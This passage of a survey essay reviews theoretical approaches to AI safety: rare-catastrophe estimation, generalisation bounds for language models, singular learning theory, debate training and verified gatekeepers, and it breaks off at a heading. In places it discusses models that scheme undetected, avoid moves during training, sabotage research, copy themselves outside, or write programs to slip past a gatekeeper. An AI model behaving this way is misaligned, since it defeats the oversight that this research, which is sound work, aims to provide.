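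In ARC's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total. But if the same unusual inputs trigger all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

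ARC has also tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outcomes in small language models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that methods using the models' internals beat simple random sampling. At that stage, however, a more ordinary technique, searching for inputs that trigger the rare outcome, did better still.

ARC then turned to simpler networks and a more precise goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose testers can afford n runs of a network. If they average the outputs for n random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by n. The principle claims that every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network itself, from which an algorithm can do as well in the same amount of time:

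squared error ≤ variance / n

The algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. If it tries 100 inputs and the output is 1 each time, it can conclude only that those 100 inputs give 1, unless the explanation provides a reason to expect the same output for other inputs.

Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, although a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. Random testing needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The explanation might be that only the first ten bits affect the output. An algorithm given this explanation can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and calculate the exact percentage.

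This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the algorithm to answer questions drawn at random from a large set, with an average error no greater than that of sampling. ARC has no formal definition of what counts as deducing an estimate from structure, so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical conjecture. Because an explanation that nobody can find would be useless, ARC also hopes that it can be built during training with about as much computation as the training itself.

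The results so far are mostly about random mathematical objects. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found an algorithm that competes with sampling, in theory and in practice, at estimating how much space several random halfspaces have in common. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as the set of inputs that switch on one neuron in a network's first layer. ARC extended the algorithm to related problems, such as estimating the chance that a random assignment of true and false satisfies a random logical formula. It has since described fairly general methods for problems of this kind, and reports progress on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers, which are still very far from a chatbot.

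*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet and expects the organisation to grow rapidly.

### What is lost without a proof

If a verifier misses a connection between two neurons, its bound is looser but still true, as in the two-neuron example, where y is indeed at most 2. An estimate from a heuristic argument that leaves out a connection may be too high or too low, and the error can't be detected from the calculation.

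The danger is greater when training optimises against the estimate. Developers who train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is low may get a safe model, or one whose catastrophes the estimator misses. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate under this kind of training. Satisfying the matching sampling principle does not guarantee this, because the principle limits only the average error over random questions. An estimator could satisfy it and still be badly wrong about a few questions, and training could push the model towards those.

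*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a related doubt about how to find the explanations. An explanation of limited size has to leave some things out. A model's secret scheming against its developers may not affect its performance in training, so a search for whatever explains that performance could miss the scheming. The search would have to capture scheming reliably without wasting space on other things that don't affect performance. A researcher who has returned to ARC commented in 2026 that ARC now has much clearer answers to most of these questions, but did not know whether the critic would find them more comforting.

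People would also have to trust the estimate without understanding the explanation. Alignment Research Center says an explanation may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network, and intends it for an algorithm to use. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, part of a survey of AI safety research, nevertheless expects success to lead to alignment methods that people can read. In a compact proof, unlike a heuristic explanation, people can check the general argument themselves.

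Even a perfect estimate would only describe how the detector labels outputs. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could produce a catastrophic output that the detector labels as safe, and treats this as a separate problem. A proof about the same detector would not rule out such outputs either.

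## Can theory predict what training will produce?

The proofs about trained networks require a finished network. Developers would gain more from a theory that let them predict what kind of system an expensive training run would produce.

A training set never determines by itself what a network will do on other inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with an unknown function f that turns a whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. Suppose that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0. But the formula

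x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits the same data if one counts modulo 19, as on a clock with 19 hours, and it gives f(0) = 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions fit, and each possible value of f(0) has an equal share of them. A learner that does better than chance must therefore prefer some functions from the start. Experience with earlier problems cannot justify the preference, because learning which preferences work is a problem of the same kind. Any theorem about the result of training has to include an assumption about these preferences, the training method's inductive bias.

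### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound expresses the inductive bias as a prior P over networks. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Training produces another probability distribution Q, for example by adding a little random noise to the final weights. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version. If the n training examples come independently from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

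true loss ≤ training loss + r √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

- The true loss is the average loss on new examples from the same source, for a network drawn from Q.
- The training loss is the same average over the n training examples.
- r is the range of the loss. It is 1 if a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0.
- KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far training has moved from the prior. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.
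- δ is the chance that the training examples are so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

Suppose n is 100,000, δ is 1%, the divergence is 5,000 nats and the network gets 2% of the training examples wrong. The square root is about 0.16, so the true error rate is at most about 18%. With a divergence of 500,000 nats, the square root is about 1.6 and the bound exceeds 100%. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate of random guessing.

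The inequality holds for every Q at once, so mathematicians can prove it before anyone trains a network. But nobody can calculate the right-hand side until training has produced Q. The bound is therefore more useful for certifying a trained network than for predicting what training will produce.

A simpler version applies to a single network h and replaces the divergence with ln(1/P(h)). If P halves a network's probability for every extra bit in its compressed file, as Solomonoff's prior does for programs, this term is proportional to the size of the file. A network that fits a lot of data and compresses to a small file then has a good guarantee.

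### Bounds for language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first useful bounds of this kind for language models. They measured loss in bits per token. Guessing at random among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits. For a 124-million-parameter network with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, they proved an upper limit on the loss of 12.12 bits, which corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of about one in 4,500.

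To get a non-vacuous bound, the researchers had to train the network in a heavily compressed form, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. It scored 10.53 bits on new text, where lower is better, against 4.35 for a network trained in the usual way. The bound for the usually trained network was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous.

One reason for the weak result was that each document counted as a single example, since the tokens within a document are not independent. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), the examples are individual tokens. The proof uses martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step may depend on all earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens of text, the method gave bounds for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, stored at two bits per parameter:

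| Model | Limit on loss (bits per token) | Limit on wrong first guesses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model has the weakest guarantee because its file is ten times the size of the smallest model's. The versions that Meta tuned for conversation also have weaker guarantees.

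These models write good text, but the bound only limits their average loss when the next token is drawn afresh for each context in the training text. It does not cover contexts that are missing from that text. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict even in a familiar context, so memorising the text would not be enough. They also found that an estimate of the quantity they bound closely tracks how well GPT-2 models of different sizes do on other tasks.

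Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, asked how such bounds change as models grow. Developers who divide their computing budget efficiently use about 20 training tokens per parameter, whatever the size of the model. If each parameter takes b bits to store, the complexity of the model per token is then about

C = (1/20) × b × ln 2

or roughly 0.1 when b is 3. In a typical case, four terms limit the gap between the training loss of the original model and the true loss of a compressed copy:

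- C times the loss of random guessing (about 11 nats) adds 1.2 nats per token.
- The variation in the loss from token to token adds 0.03.
- Mixing in a little random guessing, so that no token gets a probability near zero, adds 0.47.
- Rounding the parameters to b bits adds 0.1.

The total is about 1.8 nats, so with a training loss of about 2 nats, the true loss is at most about 3.8 nats, well below the 11 nats of random guessing. Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models. They left out the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, because it did not compress properly. Among the others, the bound improved as the models got larger.

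Of these results, this one comes closest to a forecast, because the terms follow smooth trends that researchers can extend to a model nobody has trained. But Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained the trends. A model's complexity is low partly because its loss falls along a certain curve during training, and the theory does not explain why the curve has that shape.

All these bounds hold for a compressed copy, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that they may not hold for the original. Bazinet and colleagues bound the original's error by measuring how often it disagrees with a simple substitute on unlabelled data. If the substitute is wrong at most 10% of the time and the two disagree at most 3% of the time, the original is wrong at most 13% of the time. They used this method on several networks,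 including a GPT-2 model that classifies product reviews.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use in the later stages of training, creates another difficulty. The model's behaviour determines which examples it sees, and this behaviour changes as it learns, so the examples no longer come independently from one source. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses this problem for tasks where the reward depends on checking the answer.

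### Rare acts and new situations

Even a much tighter bound would reveal little about rare harmful acts. Suppose one token in a million falls where the model could do serious harm, and the model's loss there is 10 nats too high. This raises the average loss by 0.00001 nats, while the bound from the typical case leaves room for 1.8 nats, 180,000 times as much. More data would tighten the bound only slowly. In the PAC-Bayes inequality, reducing the square-root term to one millionth takes about ten trillion independent examples, even if training has not moved from the prior.

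A low loss also doesn't show that a model is benign, because a model that perfectly predicted what people write would predict their lies and threats as well. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a bound on the quality of the text a model generates might be more relevant.

Behaviour in new situations is even harder to predict, because the theorems assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. A model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating could be consistent with all of these theorems.

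### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of which solutions an ideal Bayesian learner favours. It assigns each region of similar solutions a free energy, which for large n is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the loss per example of the best solution in the region, and λ is the region's learning coefficient. The learner weights the region in proportion to e^(−F), so a lower free energy means more weight.

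The coefficient λ measures how precisely the parameters must be set. The share of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε decreases. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss exceeds the minimum by a² + b². The settings within ε of the minimum form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is only a², b can take any value, so these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½.

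After n examples, the data cannot clearly rule out settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. These make up about n^(−λ) of all settings, and each has a weight of about e^(−nL). Multiplying this share by the weight and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula, nL + λ ln n.

In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be much smaller in a neural network, where many parameter settings give the same function. Watanabe called such models singular.

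Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 5, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. Their free energies are:

| Examples | Crude solution | Accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,146 | 1,461 |
| 48,600 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| 100,000 | 11,058 | 10,576 |

The learner gives more weight to the crude solution until it has seen about 48,600 examples, when 0.01n equals 45 ln n. After only another thousand examples, the accurate solution has about 9,000 times as much weight as the crude one. If training works similarly, a model could change how it solves a task partway through a run, even though the kind of data has not changed.

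The theory could also apply to two solutions that do equally well in training but behave differently after release. If their coefficients are 50 and 60, the first is favoured by n¹⁰ to one, which is 10⁶⁰ to one after a million examples. This is reassuring only if the benign solution has the smaller coefficient, and the formula gives no reason to expect that.

Researchers cannot compute λ exactly for a realistic network, but they can estimate it by sampling settings near the trained one and recording how the loss changes. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues did this throughout the training of small transformers and found that the estimates moved in stages, which coincided with changes in how the networks processed text. One open question on UK AISI's learning-theory agenda is whether such measurements can predict changes in a model's capability or honesty.

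The theory also differs from the way developers train. Watanabe's learner weighs all settings at once, while gradient descent follows a single path through them. Gradient descent might stay at the crude solution long after 48,600 examples if no downhill path leads to the accurate one. The claim that real training follows the free energy is therefore still a conjecture, but it can be tested.

### Training games with an honest solution

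Another approach is to design the training so that honesty is the best strategy, whatever the network's inductive bias. In debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a human judges who is right. To make a hard question manageable, one debater divides it into smaller questions and answers each. The opponent picks an answer to dispute, and the debate continues on that point until the human can settle it.

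The weakness of this version is that a dishonest debater can hide a mistake where nobody can find it. Suppose a 400-digit number is the product of two large primes, and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false. The opponent can use a fast test to verify that the number is not prime, but finding the false assertion would mean finding the factor, which takes too much computation for either debater. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

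*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, changes the opponent's task. The prover still divides the question into smaller claims, but the opponent, called the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover may challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 assertions a probability of 99%. A prover that cannot tell which one is false cannot show that any of these probabilities is wrong. The estimator therefore avoids losing without having to find the factor, and it can still reject the conclusion, which requires all 100 assertions to be true.

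The same caution can make an honest prover lose. If a correct argument has 100 steps that must all hold, and the estimator gives each a 99% probability, the judge may still have little reason to accept the conclusion. The theorem therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the conclusion. For these arguments, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. An argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence is more likely to be stable than a long mathematical proof, which is often unstable.

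A theorem of this kind describes the game's equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy. Training may never reach it. Suppose one player chooses x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take a small step in the direction that helps them most, then

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

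Adding the squares shows that the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% at every step. The distance doubles about every 140 steps, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium. Other update rules do converge in this game, but nobody has a comparable guarantee of convergence for two large neural networks in a debate. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an honest equilibrium.

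Marie Buhl and colleagues set out what else would have to be true in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four claims:

1. Training has made the AI good at the debate game.
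2. An AI that is good at the game is honest in most cases.
3. It will not become much less honest while in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. The first also requires the AI to try a wide enough range of strategies during training. A model that deliberately avoided certain moves would never receive the rewards or penalties that could change whether it makes them.

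The fourth claim is necessary because the guarantee covers only a fraction 1 − ε of cases. If ε is 0.1% and the AI reports 10,000 results, about ten may be dishonest. Other researchers might catch these by repeating the experiments, but a single bad action may be too many if it lets the AI copy itself to an outside computer. The theorem also does not guarantee that the errors are spread evenly, so all ten could fall on the results that matter most. UK AISI asks whether one could restrict what a system can do in the cases the guarantee does not cover.

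Shallow Review's *Theory* classifies this type of work as "asymptotic guarantees", because the proofs assume enough human data, training time and network capacity. It lists four papers.

### Whether a theory of deep learning is coming

Generalisation bounds, free energies and debate all leave open what gradient descent does. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of this is emerging, and proposes calling it learning mechanics. Its main reason for optimism is that researchers know the exact rule by which a network changes and can record every weight at every step, which is impossible for most complex systems in nature. The subject is hard because so many parts interact, but physicists have learned to handle such systems by predicting averages.

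Some of the theory is useful in practice. The best learning rate normally depends on the width of a network, but theorists found a way to scale a network's other settings with its width that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant. Developers can tune the learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one. Other regularities still lack an explanation. A model's loss falls as a power of its size, its data and its training computation, but no theory reliably predicts the exponents. Researchers also don't know whether deep learning in general minimises some precise measure of complexity, as one might hope from the success of the compression bounds.

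Simon and colleagues give three answers to the objection that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without success: large networks worth studying are recent, the field is now much bigger, and major sciences usually took decades to develop. They see singular learning theory as another route to the same goal.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the statistical theory of learning cannot explain general-purpose AI because it takes the inductive bias as given. They instead favour a version of Solomonoff induction whose programs can use all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can beat it only to the extent that the predictor's own code already contains information about the data. This result explains why the bias is a good one, but there is only preliminary evidence that today's AI systems approximate this method, which is uncomputable. Simon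 and colleagues find this general view plausible, but think researchers still need to show how a network's design and training lead to compression.

Supporters of learning mechanics prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, so their success would not prove that a system is benign. The theory may also be slow to explain the properties that matter most for safety. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of circuits inside networks to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. Psychology is the furthest from physics in this comparison, and they expect biology to connect the two.

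UK AISI wants to forecast when a training run is likely to produce a scheming model, so that developers can intervene before paying for it. It suggests starting with the simplest artificial settings in which a failure on new kinds of input is the most probable result of training. It describes most current explanations of the failures already seen in language models as stories made up afterwards, not theories that could have predicted those failures.

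## Can safety be proved by checking actions instead of the system?

Developers cannot yet predict what a training run will produce. Some researchers hope to avoid needing such predictions by treating the AI as untrusted and requiring a proof that each action it proposes is safe. Even a scheming AI could then take only actions that had passed the check.

### A checker between the AI and the world

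Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches. Each has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects everything outside it.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

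Suppose an AI of unknown design controls the gates of a reservoir. The dam can hold water 10 metres deep, the gates can release up to 2 metres a day, and the world model allows any inflow between 0 and 2 metres a day:

tomorrow's depth = today's depth + inflow − release

The specification requires that the depth never exceed 10 metres. One day the water is 9 metres deep and the AI proposes to release 0.5 metres. In the worst case the depth would reach 9 + 2 − 0.5 = 10.5 metres, so the verifier rejects the proposal and the gates release 2 metres by default. A proposal to release 1.2 metres passes, because the depth cannot then exceed 9.8 metres.

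Checking one day at a time is enough here. At any depth up to 10 metres, the gates can stop the water from rising by releasing 2 metres, so a safe action is always available the next day. The proof uses no information about the AI, which could be a neural network or a random-number generator.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees of differing rigour. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest, an asymptotic guarantee, is an estimate of that limit that becomes correct only as computing time grows. The world model and the specification can each be a single description, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. The reservoir's model is a set, much like an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, because it allows every inflow within a range.

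The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, the model should allow for more than can really happen. If the true inflow never exceeds 1.5 metres, less than the model allows, the proof for the reservoir still holds, and the only drawback is that the gates sometimes release water unnecessarily.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful systems need proofs of safety because tests alone cannot justify enough confidence. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. They also point out that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and they credit a deeper theory of civil engineering for the later fall in that rate to below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too,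 so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from theory.

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme along the same lines at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its aim was to build a "gatekeeper" that would use world models and proofs to vet what an AI does in a particular application. ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, the machine learning that would use them, and trials in industry.

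### Proofs for every machine

Tegmark and Omohundro go further in *Provably safe systems* (2023) and call proof the only path that guarantees controlled AGI. Their plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it will satisfy a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the check to physical machines. Suppose terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under the plan, the design software would not output a molecule without a proof that it was safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would run without a proof. Chips would not run uncertified AI programs, and chip factories would check their customers in a similar way.

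AI would do most of the work of writing the programs and finding the proofs, while people controlled the specifications. This division is possible because a proof is much easier to check than to find. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof in Metamath, a formal language that covers most of mathematics. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI they do not trust, as long as they trust the checker. In 2023 the main doubt was whether AI could find the proofs. That doubt looks less serious now that a model has improved one of Kosoy and Pathak's theorems, although verifying a large program is a different task.

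Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful programs with proofs will not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy. Researchers would have to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Nobody has come close to this for a chatbot, and the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues concerned transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. The reservoir's verifier avoids this step because it doesn't depend on the AI's inner workings.

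The claim that proof is the only path to safety rests on two arguments. The first is that a malicious AGI will very likely find a weakness in any system that hasn't been proven safe. Defenders are sensible to assume this, but a system can be secure even if no one can prove it. The second is that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This is true of whatever the proof describes, but a machine can differ from its description, as the circuit board that turned into a radio did.

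Tegmark and Omohundro report that for 15 years the code that protected US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. They use this example to show the need for better security, but it also illustrates the limits of proof, because a proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code could have been valid the whole time.

### Bounding the probability of harm

In many settings nobody can write down a reliable world model by hand. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, proposes learning one from data and staying cautious about whatever the data leave uncertain. He set out the mathematics with Michael Cohen and others in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024).

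A simple version of the argument starts with a Bayesian learner that gives each theory τ of the world a weight w(τ). For a proposed action, each theory implies a probability of harm, P(harm | τ). Let τ* be the true theory, which the learner cannot identify. Since τ* is one of the theories on the list,

w(τ*) · P(harm | τ*) ≤ the largest value of w(τ) · P(harm | τ) over all theories

Dividing both sides by w(τ*) gives a limit on the true probability of harm.

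Suppose theory A has a weight of 0.98 and predicts no harm, while theory B has a weight of 0.02 and gives harm a probability of 0.5. The weighted average probability of harm is 0.01. The largest product of a theory's weight and its harm probability is also 0.01, so if the true theory has a weight of at least 0.02, the true probability of harm is at most 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The true probability could therefore be 50 times the average, and a checker that tolerates a risk of 1% should block the action.

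The designers do not know the true theory's weight, but the checker can assume with 99% confidence that it is still at least a hundredth of its initial value. This follows from the argument behind Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent.

This checker relies on the pessimistic agent's main assumption, that the true theory is on the list. It also needs a definition of harm that makes sense under every theory. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the weights. As in Li and Teng's result about approximate prediction, that approximation can be excellent on average but badly wrong in one environment.

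### How risks add up

A small limit per action can still permit a large total risk. If each of a million independent actions causes harm with a probability of one in a million, the probability of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

A system that takes a thousand actions a second takes a million in 17 minutes. To keep the total risk over those million actions at 1%, the limit on the risk of each action would have to be about one in 100 million.

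The same arithmetic limits how much a test can show. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the test without a failure 37% of the time. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the car's failure rate is about three failures per million miles.

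Even if the actions are not independent, the total risk is at most the sum of the individual risks, and it may be far lower. For example, if a rare power cut would make every action fail and nothing else would, a million actions are no riskier than one.

If two safeguards check actions using the same faulty world model, they may miss the same harmful actions, so the second could add little protection.

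A proof like the one for the reservoir does not get weaker the longer the system runs, because it covers every day at once. The remaining risk is that the model is wrong. If engineers derive a limit of one in a billion from a model they are 99% sure of, the limit alone justifies no more than 99% confidence that the system is safe.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only to the extent that the model and measurements put into it are accurate. Formal verification has succeeded mainly with chips and software, which engineers design to behave like their mathematical descriptions. The threats that worry people most involve things like a new molecule's effect on the human body, which nobody can simulate in enough detail.

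Dickson also doubted that people could rely on a guarantee about a machine wherever the machine goes. Anyone can check a proof about a drone, but they have to inspect a particular drone's hardware to know that the proof applies to it. This is a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro, whose plan relies on hardware that enforces the rules wherever it is.

The best answer to the objection about detail is that a model can be cautious instead of detailed. The reservoir's verifier needs only an upper limit on the inflow, not a theory of the weather. Similarly, a DNA synthesiser could reject every sequence that is not on a list of harmless ones. The proof would then be about the list, which is easy to reason about, instead of the human body. But the synthesiser would also reject almost every new medicine.

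Caution rules out more useful actions when people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which makes a model based on earlier traffic inaccurate. If the model allowed for anything a driver might do, the car would have to stay parked. The problem is worse for an AI that gives advice, because some reader might respond to almost any message by doing something harmful. A worst-case model would therefore block nearly all messages, while a more permissive one would need a reliable theory of human behaviour.

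The approach therefore suits systems that affect the world through a few channels people understand, such as valves, switches and access rights. Some of the most dangerous systems are of this kind, including nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, where Tegmark and Omohundro would start. They also point out that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even in simple cases, though, a specification can leave out a danger. The reservoir specification doesn't cover the village downstream, which a release of 2 metres might flood.

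### Rice's theorem

The best-known mathematical objection is that Rice's theorem, which Kosoy cited against trying to predict arbitrary agents, also rules out a general test of safety. The proof starts from Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

Suppose a program D could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program G that reads the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G runs forever if D answers yes and stops if D answers no. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of what D answers, so D is wrong about G and cannot exist.

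Rice's theorem extends this to any property that depends only on what programs visibly do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Take the property "never opens the valve":

1. A program that runs forever and does nothing visible has the property. Call it z.
2. Choose a program q that lacks the property, such as one that opens the valve at once.
3. For any program M and input w, write a program r that first runs M on w, with no visible effect, and then behaves like q.
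4. If M never stops, r behaves like z and never opens the valve. If M stops, r opens it.
5. An algorithm that could decide whether r opens the valve would therefore decide whether M stops, which no algorithm can do for every M and w.

If z lacks the property in question, the same argument works with a q that has it.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, because the argument depends on programs like r, whose behaviour is tied to an arbitrary puzzle. A program with no instruction that can open the valve is safe, and anyone can confirm this by reading it. Engineers have proved properties of much larger programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system, by designing the code and the proof together. Developers who want a proof must accept only programs that they can check.

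### Systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw the same lesson in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. The undecidability claim in their title is about arbitrary AI systems, and Rice's theorem supports it for those systems. They recommend building AI from parts and operations that preserve a proven property, so that every system built this way has it too.

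Melo and colleagues assume that developers have a judge, a program that reads an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. If a model always stops, developers can run the judge on each output and replace any it rejects with a default answer that the judge accepts. The judge then accepts every output of the combined system. The proof is sound and applies to any model that always stops, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves the hard part, writing the judge, to someone else.

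An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of operations, but an agent that runs a language model in a loop may never stop. Even if the agent stops, a judge that checks each output separately might approve every step of a harmful plan. Melo and colleagues propose making the agent stop after a limited number of steps, which they claim makes its alignment decidable.

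That claim also requires a limit on the size of the inputs. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program M for n steps and give a harmful answer if M has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, but it is harmless on all inputs only if M never stops, so no algorithm can determine for every M whether the program is harmless. With a limit on input size, there are finitely many cases, and a computer could in principle try them all.

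In practice there are usually too many states to check. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ states as a tractable number, but a computer with a megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000. Even 2⁸⁰ is barely feasible, since a billion computers that each checked a billion states a second would need two weeks.

### Finite rulebooks

A more recent theorem concerns an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, requires the gatekeeper to back every verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check. The results differ between rules:

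| Rule | Is there evidence for every violation? | Is there evidence for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

A record of a program performing the forbidden operation proves a violation, but no finite record proves that the program will never perform it, because it could do so at the next step. The rule that requests must eventually be answered is even harder to check, because a finite record can't prove a violation either. A request that has gone unanswered for a year might still get an answer.

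One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove the conjecture for centuries. Testing the program for a million steps does not trigger the forbidden operation.

Pérez-Acle also shows that every sound rulebook fails to certify some safe program that is about as long as the rulebook's evidence-checking program. This program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it as safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. A sound rulebook cannot certify the program, because the program would then find the evidence and perform the operation. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe.

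A time limit makes every case decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this. Someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies, so a verdict reached well before the time limit is wrong. This is why the finiteness of real computers helps little in practice: a machine with m bits of memory can pass through 2ᵐ states before it repeats one.

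The proofs support the title, with its emphasis on "every". They assume a language that can express any computation, and the main theorem also assumes unlimited running time. Pérez-Acle does not claim that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. A gatekeeper works if it admits every required program and no forbidden ones, even if it rejects other safe programs. The Linux kernel already has such a gatekeeper, which accepts only extensions it can prove safe. Proof-carrying code is another example, because a program that arrives without a proof does not run.

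Pérez-Acle measured how often the difficulty arises in 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while 128 steps missed none. These counts exclude programs that the simulation could not classify as safe or unsafe. Random programs are also a poor guide to those an AI would write to get past the gatekeeper. But if the AI has to supply the proof that its program is safe, it gains nothing by writing one that is hard to judge.

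### The "Alignment Trap"

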